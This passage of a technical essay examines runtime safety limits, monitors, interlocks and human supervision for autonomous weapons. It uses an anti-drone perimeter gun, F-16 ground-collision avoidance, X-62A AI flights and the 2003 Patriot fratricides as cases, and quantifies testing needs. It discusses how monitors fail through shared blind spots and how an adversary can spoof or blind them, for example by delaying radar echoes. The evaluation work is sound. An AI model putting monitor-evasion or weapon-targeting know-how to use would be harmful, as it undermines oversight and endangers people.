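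Limits can conflict, as when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its geofence, the boundary of the area where it may fly. A system with separate backups might avoid the ground first and cross the geofence while doing so. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that stays within both limits, but Hobbs and colleagues say such a system costs much more and takes longer to build.

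The standard doesn't cover a gun on the ground, but its structure suits one well:

| Limit | What the monitor checks | What the backup does |
|---|---|---|
| Firing sector | The barrel's direction and speed, from a separate sensor | Brakes the turret and cuts the firing circuit |
| Geofence | Whether the target is above the approved open ground | Cuts the firing circuit |
| Time limit | Minutes since the supervisor armed the gun | Disarms it unless the supervisor renews the approval |
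| Burst limit | Seconds of continuous fire | Stops the burst |
| Interlock | Whether the gate to the ground in front of the gun is open | Keeps the gun disarmed |

A gun has a big advantage over an aircraft because it can hold fire, while an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Holding fire can't hit a helicopter, though it may let a drone through. But no backup can recall a round, so all these limits have to act before the shot. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most runtime filters protect the vehicle and don't check whether carrying out an order makes sense for the mission. The gun's limits likewise control where and when it fires, and leave the choice of target to the classifier.

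An interlock prevents two conditions from occurring together, as when a lift can't move while its doors are open. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a monitor that forbids sudden manoeuvres while one robot is physically attached to another. Such an interlock might have prevented the capsizing off California in June 2025, when a drone boat's autonomy switched on while the boat was under tow. The drone boat's rule to stay 80 metres from other objects was presumably meant for safety, but it may have made the accident worse while the boat was on a towline.

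### Twelve F-16s and thirteen pilots

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has the longest record of success. It compares a possible recovery path with a digital map of the terrain. If that path is about to come within a buffer distance of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

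The system has saved at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since the US Air Force began using it in 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) attributes this count to Tal Galaor, who heads the Israeli division of Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers. She announced that Israel would install it on its own F-16s. In September 2026 Aviation Week reported that the US Navy would install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

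According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground had accounted for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. The count of saved aircraft can't confirm that figure, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

According to the U.S. Air Force, the developers tested the system in 103 flights, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If the recoveries were independent, the failure rate is below about 1 in 560 recoveries with 95 per cent confidence. A cautious tester who counted each flight as one trial could claim only that it is below about 1 in 35 flights. Even so, testers can stage the event a protection system guards against as often as their budget allows, so the team gathered far more evidence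 than it could have by waiting for pilots to lose consciousness.

Preventing collisions was the third priority in the requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The engineers concluded that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground. One pilot said a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

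Ground collision fits the three premises unusually well. Everyone agrees that the aircraft must not hit the ground, the terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and engineers have an accurate model of how an F-16 pulls up. It also helped that the untrusted controller was a human pilot, who rarely flies towards the ground on purpose. A learned controller might approach the limit much more often.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

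The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that software can fly, has provided some evidence about learned controllers. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that AI controlled the aircraft on 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, including in dogfights against simulated opponents. DARPA found no major problems, though the aircraft behaved somewhat differently than it had in simulations.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team had flown 21 test flights and made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software by the end of 2023. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning. The AI also flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it at 1,200 miles per hour.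 Pilots on board could independently disconnect the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

The overnight updates support the claim that independent protection lets engineers change an algorithm quickly. But the last line of protection was a trained pilot, who can recognise dangers that nobody specified in advance. There were also only 21 flights. Even if all of them had used the same software and none had needed a pilot to step in, the testers could claim only that pilots would need to step in on fewer than 13 per cent of flights.

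Automatic limits flew on the same aircraft in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup that made a level 180-degree turn. The backup's share was

λ = e^(−βh)

where β is a constant and h is again zero at the edge of the safe set, so the backup took over completely there and had almost no influence far inside. In 14 tests over five flights, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force (the load from acceleration, in multiples of gravity).

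The researchers report that the system enforced the limits in every test, although the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. In their model of the aircraft, keeping the command within the limit also kept the g-force within it, but the real controls took time to respond and overshot. This small overshoot was harmless here, but it shows why engineers need a margin between the limit they enforce and the limit the aircraft must not exceed.

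A human was at the controls in those tests. An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), applied similar limits to a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

In April 2026 the Air Force ran two more programmes with the aircraft. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in one, an AI agent used a live infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes the other, in which engineers installed another company's agent and tested safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. Testers would most want to know how often an agent approached a limit and how often the rules stopped it, but neither account reports these figures.

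### The combat aircraft of 2026

The US Air Force is also buying collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Its design standard separates the autonomy software from the airframe so that different companies' software can fly the same aircraft. In a four-hour test in February 2026, described by the Lieber Institute, Collins Aerospace software flew a YFQ-42A on high-level commands from an operator on the ground, who could intervene at any time. In April, Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft switched between three companies' software during a three-hour flight. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that by July the Air Force was also testing F-16s fitted for AI control, with people supervising.

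An air force that can replace an aircraft's algorithm in mid-flight has a strong reason to keep the safety limits outside that algorithm. The Talon IQ flight showed that an aircraft can switch from one company's software to another's and keep flying, but it didn't show that one set of limits can contain all three programs. To test this, testers could fly the aircraft towards the same geofence many times under each program and count how often it approaches the boundary and how often it crosses.

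### Multiplying the risks

Those two counts are enough to calculate how often the system will break a limit. Suppose the gun's aiming software approaches the edge of the sector in a dangerous way once per 100 hours. Each approach is a demand on the protection, which fails once per 1,000 demands. The rate of violations is

1/100 per hour × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000 per hour

or one every 100,000 hours. The multiplication is valid only if whatever pushes the software towards the limit doesn't also make the protection more likely to fail.

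This approach requires far fewer tests. In this table, testers show each part with 97.5 per cent confidence, which gives at least 95 per cent confidence in the combination.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Time, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| The whole gun violates the limit at most once per 100,000 hours | 299,573 hours without a violation | 34 years |
| The software approaches the limit at most once per 100 hours | 2,000 hours with no more than 11 approaches | 12 weeks |
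| The protection fails at most once per 1,000 demands | 3,688 staged demands without a failure | 2.6 days at one a minute |

Testing the parts separately takes about three months instead of 34 years. (Software that approaches the limit once every 200 hours would have about a 70 per cent chance of passing its part.)

The calculation still depends on the algorithm. If a retrained version approaches the edge once an hour, violations will occur once every 1,000 hours, a hundred times as often as before, even though the protection is unchanged. After retraining, testers have to measure the approach rate again but don't have to re-verify the protection.

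To show that safety doesn't depend on the algorithm, testers would have to assume that it constantly tries to exceed the limit, perhaps once a minute. To keep violations to one per 100,000 hours, the protection could then fail only once in 6 million attempts. Showing that takes about 18 million staged attempts without a failure, which at one a minute is again 34 years. Trials alone therefore can't show that safety is independent of the algorithm. That requires a mathematical proof that the protection works from every state, and trials to check the proof's assumptions.

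Protection that rarely acts can also break without anyone noticing. If the brake develops a hidden fault once per 10,000 hours on average, and the unit checks it every T hours, the brake is broken T/20,000 of the time. With a weekly check, it would fail on about 1 demand in 119. Checking every ten hours reduces that to 1 in 2,000, which leaves room for other causes of failure within the target of 1 in 1,000.

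### Testing the protection itself

The most direct way to test the protection is to cause faults deliberately, which engineers call fault injection. The Department of Defense recommends a test interface that lets testers alter sensor readings, insert software faults and override control algorithms. With the gun unloaded, testers could replace the aiming software with a program that always swings the turret towards the edge at full speed and sends the command to fire. They could then freeze the angle sensor's reading, delay its messages, or cut power to the monitor, and confirm that the gun stops and disarms each time.

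A monitor that acts on bad data can cause the accident it should prevent. If the F-16's navigation unit failed, the collision-avoidance system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore required the system to stay inactive if a part it relies on fails. Hobbs and colleagues suggest checking incoming data for implausible values and for missing "heartbeats", the regular signals that show a component is still running. When the F-16's protection shuts itself off, the pilot keeps flying, but the safer response for the gun is to disarm.

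Formal verification proves a property for every state of a model. While the turret moves towards the edge, the rate of change of h is −2ω(a + u). Under full braking u = −a, so the rate is zero and h can't fall. A turret that is recoverable when the brake takes hold therefore stops inside the sector, whatever its direction and speed. This proof covers more cases than testers could try, but it depends on the brake always delivering 200 degrees per second squared. A worn brake that delivers only 150 needs 12 degrees instead of 9 to stop the turret from 60 degrees per second. Testers should measure the brake when it is hot, cold, wet and worn, and the engineers should put the lowest result into the model. They also have to verify that the monitor's code does the calculation correctly.

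To measure needless interventions, testers need to run ordinary trials as well as attacks. Hobbs and colleagues recommend recording how often and how long the backup takes control, how much it changes the commands, and how close the system really was to the limit. In the earlier example, the gun stopped 65 per cent of drones against a requirement of 60. If the protection wrongly blocks one good shot in ten, the gun will stop only 59 per cent. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes designs in which the safe part passes information to the complex part so that the system falls back less often. That may help the gun stop more drones, but testers would have to check that the extra connection can't carry faults from the complex part to the safe part.

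Testers should measure the switching delay from when they inject a fault to when the turret stops, and compare the longest delay with the figure in the design. An average can hide a dangerously long delay, since a monitor that normally takes 0.05 seconds may take 0.15 when five drones are in view and the computer is busy. The trials should therefore use the gun's own computer under its heaviest load. The Department of Defense warns that monitoring itself takes computing power, and that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. The turret's boundary has only two dimensions, angle and speed. A boundary that also protected helicopters would need each helicopter's position, speed and likely path, and the monitor would have to get these from a source other than the classifier it checks.

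## What such limits cannot guarantee

A stop on the turret can keep the perimeter gun from firing at the barracks behind it, but it can't protect a friendly helicopter in front of the gun, because helicopters and hostile drones can fly through the same airspace.

The argument for architectural bounds assumes that engineers can specify every state the system must avoid, that a monitor will detect danger in time, and that a backup controller can then always prevent it. These assumptions are reasonable for the turret's angle, but much less so for several of the gun's worst hazards.

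### Harms that are not places

Instruments can measure angle, speed, height or time without identifying anything, but no instrument can measure whether an aircraft is friendly. The closest substitute is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio on the ground sends a coded signal and a transponder on the aircraft replies. If there is no reply, the aircraft may be an enemy, its transponder may be broken, or it may be a friendly drone without one.

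A monitor that enforces the rule "never shoot a friendly aircraft" has to identify friendly aircraft, which is the job engineers didn't trust the classifier to do. If they give the monitor its own classifier, testers face the same problem of finding out how often it is wrong.

The problem is older than machine learning. Phalanx and Goalkeeper are automatic guns from the 1970s that defend ships against incoming missiles. Operators set limits on properties such as a target's speed and angle of approach, and the guns engage anything within those limits. Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy* that they also destroy friendly targets that meet the same criteria.

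In February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone near the Mexican border, and the drone turned out to belong to US Customs and Border Protection, Funk and Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press. According to DroneXL (2026), the agency had not told the Pentagon it was flying there. TWZ identified the weapon as a LOCUST laser and described the drone as small. A limit on where the laser could point would not have helped the military tell this drone from a smuggler's, but notice of the flight from Customs and Border Protection might have.

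People make these mistakes with conventional weapons too. In 2024 a German frigate in the Red Sea fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 drone and missed with both (Sprenger, *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*, 2024). In September 2025 Danish soldiers fired 43 shots at what they took for a drone. sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) reports new evidence, contradicting the military's account, that they may have been shooting at a passenger plane.

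In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that suspicion fell on at least one crewed Kuwaiti fighter. It would therefore be unfair to blame autonomy for every case of mistaken identity, or to expect that requiring a human to decide when to fire would prevent them all.

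A map cannot show where an attack stops being proportionate. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, write that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into a system's architecture, and that doing so is arguably impossible. A geofence around a hospital is still worth having because it protects the hospital, but it does not protect a family driving past a target a kilometre away.

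### A monitor with the same blind spots

The earlier estimate of one violation in 100,000 hours assumed that whatever pushes the aiming software towards the edge of the sector doesn't also disable the protection.

If the aiming software and the monitor both read the turret's angle from one sensor, a single fault can cause a dangerous approach to the edge and disable the protection against it. Suppose the sensor sticks. The software keeps turning the turret because the reading never reaches the intended angle. The monitor receives the same reading, calculates that the barrel is still far from the edge, and does not intervene.

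Let r be the rate of dangerous approaches, q the chance that the protection fails for unrelated reasons, and c the share of approaches whose cause also blinds the monitor. The rate of violations is then

r[c + (1 − c)q]

With one approach per 100 hours and q at 1 in 1,000, even a small c does a lot of damage:

| Approaches that also blind the monitor | Average time between violations |
|---|---|
| None | 100,000 hours |
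| 0.1 per cent | 50,000 hours |
| 1 per cent | 9,100 hours |
| 5 per cent | 2,000 hours |

At 5 per cent, making the monitor ten times as reliable in every other respect lengthens the average time between violations by less than 2 per cent. Adding a second angle sensor would help far more.

The staged demands that testers used to measure the protection would not reveal c, because a test program swung the turret while the sensor was working. To show from naturally occurring approaches that c is below 0.1 per cent, testers would need 2,995 approaches without a joint failure. At one approach per 100 hours, that would take 34 years, as long as testing the whole gun without separating its parts.

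Testers can save most of that time by deliberately triggering the likely causes of a joint failure. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) says that a safety case for such designs has to examine shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory. For the gun, testers could jam the angle sensor, lower the supply voltage and overload the computer, and check each time whether the aiming software and the monitor fail together. These trials cover only the causes that testers have thought to list.

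There may be no independent source to check an identification against. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that some essential perception tasks can be solved only with machine learning. A second angle sensor is cheap, but another learned component may be the only way to check whether a distant shape is a drone or a bird.

### Enemies who attack the monitor

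An enemy can make c much larger than it would be by chance. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns mobile-phone networks, observes that the strongest existing guarantee for an imperfect monitor assumes random errors with known statistics. Deliberate corruption of the monitor's measurements doesn't produce errors of that kind, and the monitor may then be unable to determine whether it should switch to the backup. If the enemy can blind the monitor whenever the software approaches a limit, c is 100 per cent and the monitor provides no protection.

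An enemy can also exploit the limits to stop the gun from firing. The gun may fire only at targets between 100 and 600 metres away, and its radar calculates distance from how long an echo takes to return. A drone could carry a device that receives the radar pulse and repeats it a microsecond late. If the radar followed the late echo, a drone at 500 metres would appear to be at 650. The monitor would then enforce the limit as designed and forbid the gun to fire while the drone kept approaching.

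In *Compliance by Design II*, published by the Lieber Institute, Gerald Mako defends runtime limits as an aid to legal review but accepts that jamming can disrupt how a system combines its sensor data. Testers should therefore attack the monitor's inputs as well as the classifier's, and record both the shots the monitor wrongly allowed and the good shots that the attacks caused it to block.

### When holding fire costs lives

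Holding fire is safe for a helicopter, but may not be for people asleep in the barracks.

Early on 28 January 2024, the radar at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, picked up an unknown object. The watch team was following a friendly drone that was coming in to land, and nobody assessed the object as a threat or ordered people to take cover. Four minutes later an attack drone hit the living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people, according to an Army investigation described by Stars and Stripes (2025). The base had only electronic defences against drones, and the Army had turned down its request for a system that could shoot them down. The case shows that people can die when a defence fails to act, though it doesn't show that an autonomous gun would have saved anyone.

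It also shows how an enemy might exploit a safety rule. The attackers may have timed the strike for the landing. If an interlock disarmed the perimeter gun whenever a friendly drone returned, anyone who watched the base for a week could learn when to attack.

Stopping is not always safe for a vehicle either. A lorry that stops when its monitor finds a fault may stop in an ambush. In July 2025, one of the Navy's drone boats stalled and another ran into it.

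*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for this trade-off between safety and useful performance. Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it. Residual hazard is how far the monitored system still falls short of a perfect model. Availability cost is how much useful performance the monitor takes away.

Suppose an extra monitor reduces the gun's wrong orders to fire from 10 to 2 per 1,000 aircraft passes, but also reduces the share of drones the gun stops from 65% to 55%. In a year with 100 aircraft passes during alerts and 20 attacks by single drones, the monitor would prevent 0.8 wrong orders and let two more drones through, on average. In a war with 200 attacks a year, it would let 20 more through. Reduced availability would lose a warehouse robot some time, but for the gun it also reduces safety, and the best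 setting of the limit changes with the threat.

### Each within its limits, dangerous together

Suppose two guns have overlapping sectors, and each holds fire when a crewed aircraft is within 50 metres of its own line of fire. A helicopter pilot sees tracer from one gun, turns away from it, and flies across the other gun's line of fire just after its rounds have left. Both guns stayed within their limits. They could also stay within every limit while both shooting at the nearest drone and letting the next one through.

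The guns could avoid this by sharing their targets and lines of fire, but then engineers have to decide what the guns do when the link fails. If the guns hold fire, an enemy can stop all of them by jamming the link. If they keep firing, they lose the protection the link provided. Ten guns make 45 pairs, so testers can't try every pair in many conditions. They can start with the pairs whose sectors overlap and cut the link mid-engagement.

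### Two Patriot accidents in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units made 11 engagements. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that nine were against Iraqi missiles and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three people. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the accidents at the request of the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre.

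On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria in Patriot's computer were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system didn't answer, most likely because the power supply had failed without any warning to the crew.

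The battery hadn't loaded the codes for another IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had little information about other aircraft in the area. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired on the Tornado. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed.

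The two men in the Tornado died even though both crews had stayed within their limits. The battery crew had followed the rules for self-defence, and the Tornado crew had followed the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft. But whoever wrote those procedures hadn't taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes another limit that commanders then added. Units left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before each shot. Later in the war, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired as soon as a launcher was ready. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor found a US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker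 and destroyed it.

The standby setting was an interlock, and it worked mechanically. It failed as a safeguard because the person who released it didn't know, or had forgotten in the rush, what the rest of the system would do next.

After the second accident the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

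Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, a rate of 18 per cent. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so this was also about one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, estimated that the 60 or so Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a very small chance of error per observation could therefore produce an accident.

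The board put the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one, and found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly. Even if only one friendly aircraft in 1,000 had failed to answer, there would have been four such aircraft for every enemy missile, so a failure to answer would have been poor evidence of an enemy on its own.

More testing might not have prevented either accident. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft. The developers didn't fully fix the problem, and the operators' training didn't include the warnings.

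### The supervisor as one more limit

The perimeter gun's supervisor is a human monitor who detects and stops bad decisions. Earlier calculations assumed that the supervisor catches nine in ten of them. The formula for shared causes applies here too, because whatever confuses the classifier may also confuse the person looking at its output.

Suppose supervisors veto 95 per cent of wrong decisions when one object is in view, but only 40 per cent when five drones are approaching. If nine in ten test cases involve a single object, the average veto rate in testing will be just under 90 per cent. If four in five real errors happen during attacks by five drones, supervisors will catch only 51 per cent of them overall, and almost five times as many wrong shots will get through as expected from the test results.

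Long quiet periods also make automated weapons hard to supervise. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Air defence systems had long been required to operate under "positive human control". According to Hawley, nobody had ever clearly defined that term, and people treated the requirement as met if anyone at all was at the console.

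The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot's operators more control. That would probably help when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, as they did in 2003. But a veto helps least in a mass attack, when the weapon has to make the most decisions. Hawley warns that operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed by a large salvo, and that automation is clearly necessary in that case.

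Newer systems raise similar doubts. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Mako concedes something similar about operators who supervise several autonomous systems at once.

### Testing the operator and the machine together

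A designer who wants to count the supervisor's veto as protection has to measure how well it works. The Department of Defense admits in its guidebook that its models and measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature. The test interface that inserts faults into the gun can also record the supervisor's workload. Testers can use it to find out how often supervisors stop a wrong shot, how long they take, and how much they just follow the label on the screen.

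To show with 95 per cent confidence that supervisors catch at least nine in ten wrong decisions, testers need 29 independent trials without a miss. Running all 29 in one afternoon would be unrealistic, because a supervisor who sees a wrong decision every ten minutes will look for the next one, whereas a supervisor in real use may wait months. Inserting one mistake per eight-hour shift, at an unpredictable time, is more realistic but takes 29 shifts.

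The testers also need to test many supervisors. If ten people each face ten mistakes, and each person's results have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the 100 trials provide only about as much information as 27 independent ones.

The average time to veto a shot matters less than the share of vetoes that arrive before the gun fires. Suppose a trial gives these results:

| Time available | Wrong decisions vetoed in time |
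|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 50 per cent |
| 4 seconds | 80 per cent |
| 6 seconds | 95 per cent |

If the gun waits six seconds instead of four before firing, three quarters of the missed vetoes are prevented. But a drone flying at 30 metres per second gets 60 metres closer in the two extra seconds, so testers should check how many more drones reach the base.

To measure how much supervisors rely on a classifier's label, testers can show two groups of them the same recording of a helicopter. One group sees only the sensor images, and the other also sees the classifier's wrong label, "drone". If 10 of 50 people in the first group would let the gun fire, and 30 of 50 in the second, the label has tripled the number of mistakes. Testers also need cases with correct labels, because a supervisor who distrusts every label would do well on this test but would then veto shots at real drones.

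The F/A-18 accident suggests another simple test. Before supervisors press a button, testers can ask them what the gun will do next, in each mode and with each interlock on or off. If a supervisor wrongly thinks "ready" means "wait", testers have found a fault in the design or the training before it causes a death.

The trials should also include surprises. The Defense Science Board recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios without briefing them beforehand. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of later software, especially when events didn't follow the script. For the gun, testers could cut the radio link to the airfield, fly a helicopter without a transponder, and start a second attack while the supervisor is dealing with the first. They should score the crew and the gun as one system, since the danger to a helicopter pilot is the same whichever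 of them makes the mistake.

### What defenders of limits can reply

The more careful supporters of runtime assurance don't claim that a monitor can replace other evidence. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* treats architecture, testing and verification as three incomplete sources of evidence. The monitor is meant to cover what they leave out, but it depends on them for its thresholds and verified rules.

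Defenders can also narrow the envelope. Schraagen argues that every weapon's autonomy has limits, and that these limits make human control possible. The ships' guns can destroy a friendly target, but navies use them as a last resort, against objects rather than people, and with a human watching who can disable them. Restrictions on area, time and target type reduce how often the gun has to recognise a target, but don't help it do so.

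For the perimeter gun, the benefit is easy to calculate. Let H be the number of wrong shots at friendly aircraft that the commander will accept per year, N the number of such aircraft that cross the sector each year while the gun is armed, and m the share of wrong orders that later checks miss. The software's failure rate per aircraft can then be no higher than

H / (N × m)

The commander in the earlier example accepted one wrong decision in ten years, so H is 0.1.

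| Limits in place | N | m | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed only during alerts | 100 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Also a flight corridor outside the sector, used by 95 per cent of aircraft | 5 | 1 | 1 in 50 | 149 |
| Also an IFF check that blocks four in five wrong orders | 5 | 0.2 | 1 in 10 | 29 |

The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for the same reason. Drawing a corridor on the map takes almost no effort, and in this case it reduces the number of required passes by 95 per cent.

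The last row is worrying, because few pilots would fly near a gun that orders fire at one in ten helicopters. It is also correct only if aircraft outside the corridor usually have a working transponder. A helicopter with an electrical failure may have lost both its navigation and its IFF, so the IFF check is probably least able to protect the five aircraft that stray into the sector each year. Testers should fly some of the 149 passes with the transponder off and from unexpected directions, and shouldn't credit the check with blocking four in five until it has done so in those conditions.

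Independent sensors partly solve the problem of shared blind spots. *Synergistic Simplex* notes that different algorithms or kinds of sensor have fewer failures in common than copies of the same computer channel, which remain vulnerable to the same design faults. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the example of checking distances from a laser scanner against those from a pair of cameras, and treats such monitors as one of several layers of defence. If a separate angle sensor reduced c from 5 to 0.5 per cent, the gun would violate its sector about once in 17,000 hours instead of once in 2,000.

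To guard against misidentification, a simple rule could forbid the gun from firing at anything with a radar echo at least as large as a helicopter's. That would protect most helicopters even if the classifier mislabelled them. It would not protect a small friendly drone, and an enemy could fit a cheap reflector to a hostile drone to stop the gun from firing at it. The rule may still be a good one for a base that has many helicopters and another defence against drones.

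Given these replies, the claim that hard limits can replace perfecting the algorithm still holds for hazards that depend on where the barrel points, how long the gun fires and when someone can arm it. For hazards that depend on what the target is, limits reduce how good the algorithm has to be, but testers still have to show that it is that good. Limits can only hinder the gun's main job of stopping drones, so all the evidence that it does this job well has to come from testing its performance.

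### The gun's hazards, one by one

"Bounded" in this table means that engineers can keep the hazard within a stated limit whatever the classifier does, as long as the protection works and cannot fail from the same cause as the software.

| Hazard | What limits can do | Evidence still needed about the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The gun fires outside its sector | Bounded by a turret stop with its own angle sensor | How often the aiming software approaches the edge, unless a proof covers every approach |
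| A burst lasts too long | Bounded by a separate timer | None |
| The gun fires while technicians are in front of it | Bounded by the gate interlock, if the gate is the only way in | None |
| Rounds that miss a drone hit a helicopter behind it | Reduced by flight corridors and by sharing aircraft positions | How often the software orders fire with an aircraft near the line of fire |
| The gun mistakes a helicopter for a drone | Reduced by corridors, IFF and a limit on radar size | The classifier's error rate on helicopters, including those without a working transponder |
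| The gun shoots down a friendly drone | Reduced if other units report their flights | Whether the software can tell friendly drones from hostile ones at all |
| Several guns endanger an aircraft together | Reduced by separate sectors and a shared link | How the guns choose targets together, with and without the link |
| The supervisor releases the gun by mistake | Reduced by clear displays and a second confirmation | What the software does after each command, in trials with real crews |
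| Jamming or false signals mislead the monitor | Reduced by different kinds of sensor | How the software behaves when its inputs are false |
| A lawful shot causes excessive civilian harm | Reduced by restricting places and times | Whether its estimates of harm are sound, though a person still has to judge what is excessive |
| A hostile drone gets through | Not reduced, and often made worse | The share of drones the gun stops with every limit switched on |

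## Building an assurance case from the evidence

The perimeter gun's testers now have flight logs, simulator results, a hazard analysis, a proof about the turret's brake and recordings of supervisors at work. None of these shows on its own that the base should switch the gun on. The team needs an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Tate and colleagues divide such a case into an explicit claim, the evidence that bears on it, and an argument connecting the two.

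The argument is the easiest part of an assurance case to leave out. Suppose the claim is that the gun rarely mistakes a helicopter for a drone, and the evidence is 299 passes without that mistake. The argument is the explanation of why passes that two pilots flew over a test range in June are a good guide to how the gun will perform at a coastal base in January. Nobody can check that explanation unless it is written down. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that claims and evidence without a sound argument create only the appearance of assurance.

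### Drawing the argument

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the term "warrant" for the reason evidence supports a claim. SERC's *Validation Framework for Assuring Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Systems* proposes software tools based on his scheme that would require engineers to supply a warrant each time they use evidence to support a claim.

Many safety engineers draw their cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The drawing is a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

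| Element | Shape | Example for the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | Supervisors veto at least nine in ten wrong orders to fire |
| Strategy (how smaller claims support a larger one) | Parallelogram | Deal separately with each way the gun could cause harm |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Records of 29 supervisor trials |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | The operating envelope and the software version |
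| Assumption | Oval marked A | About 100 friendly aircraft cross the sector during alerts each year |
| Goal with no support yet | Rectangle with a diamond below it | Supervisors perform as well at night |

An alternative notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, puts the argument in its own box between a claim and its support, which makes a missing argument easier to notice. Both notations let a reviewer point to the specific box they doubt, though neither makes the evidence stronger.

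### A small case for the gun

The top claim should cover one site and one task:

> During alerts at the coastal base, against one to three quadcopters within the approved envelope, the gun running software version 7 will fire at a friendly aircraft at most once in ten years on average. It will fire outside its sector at most once in 100,000 hours.

Nobody could refute a claim that the gun is "safe", but evidence could refute this one. Three smaller claims support it.

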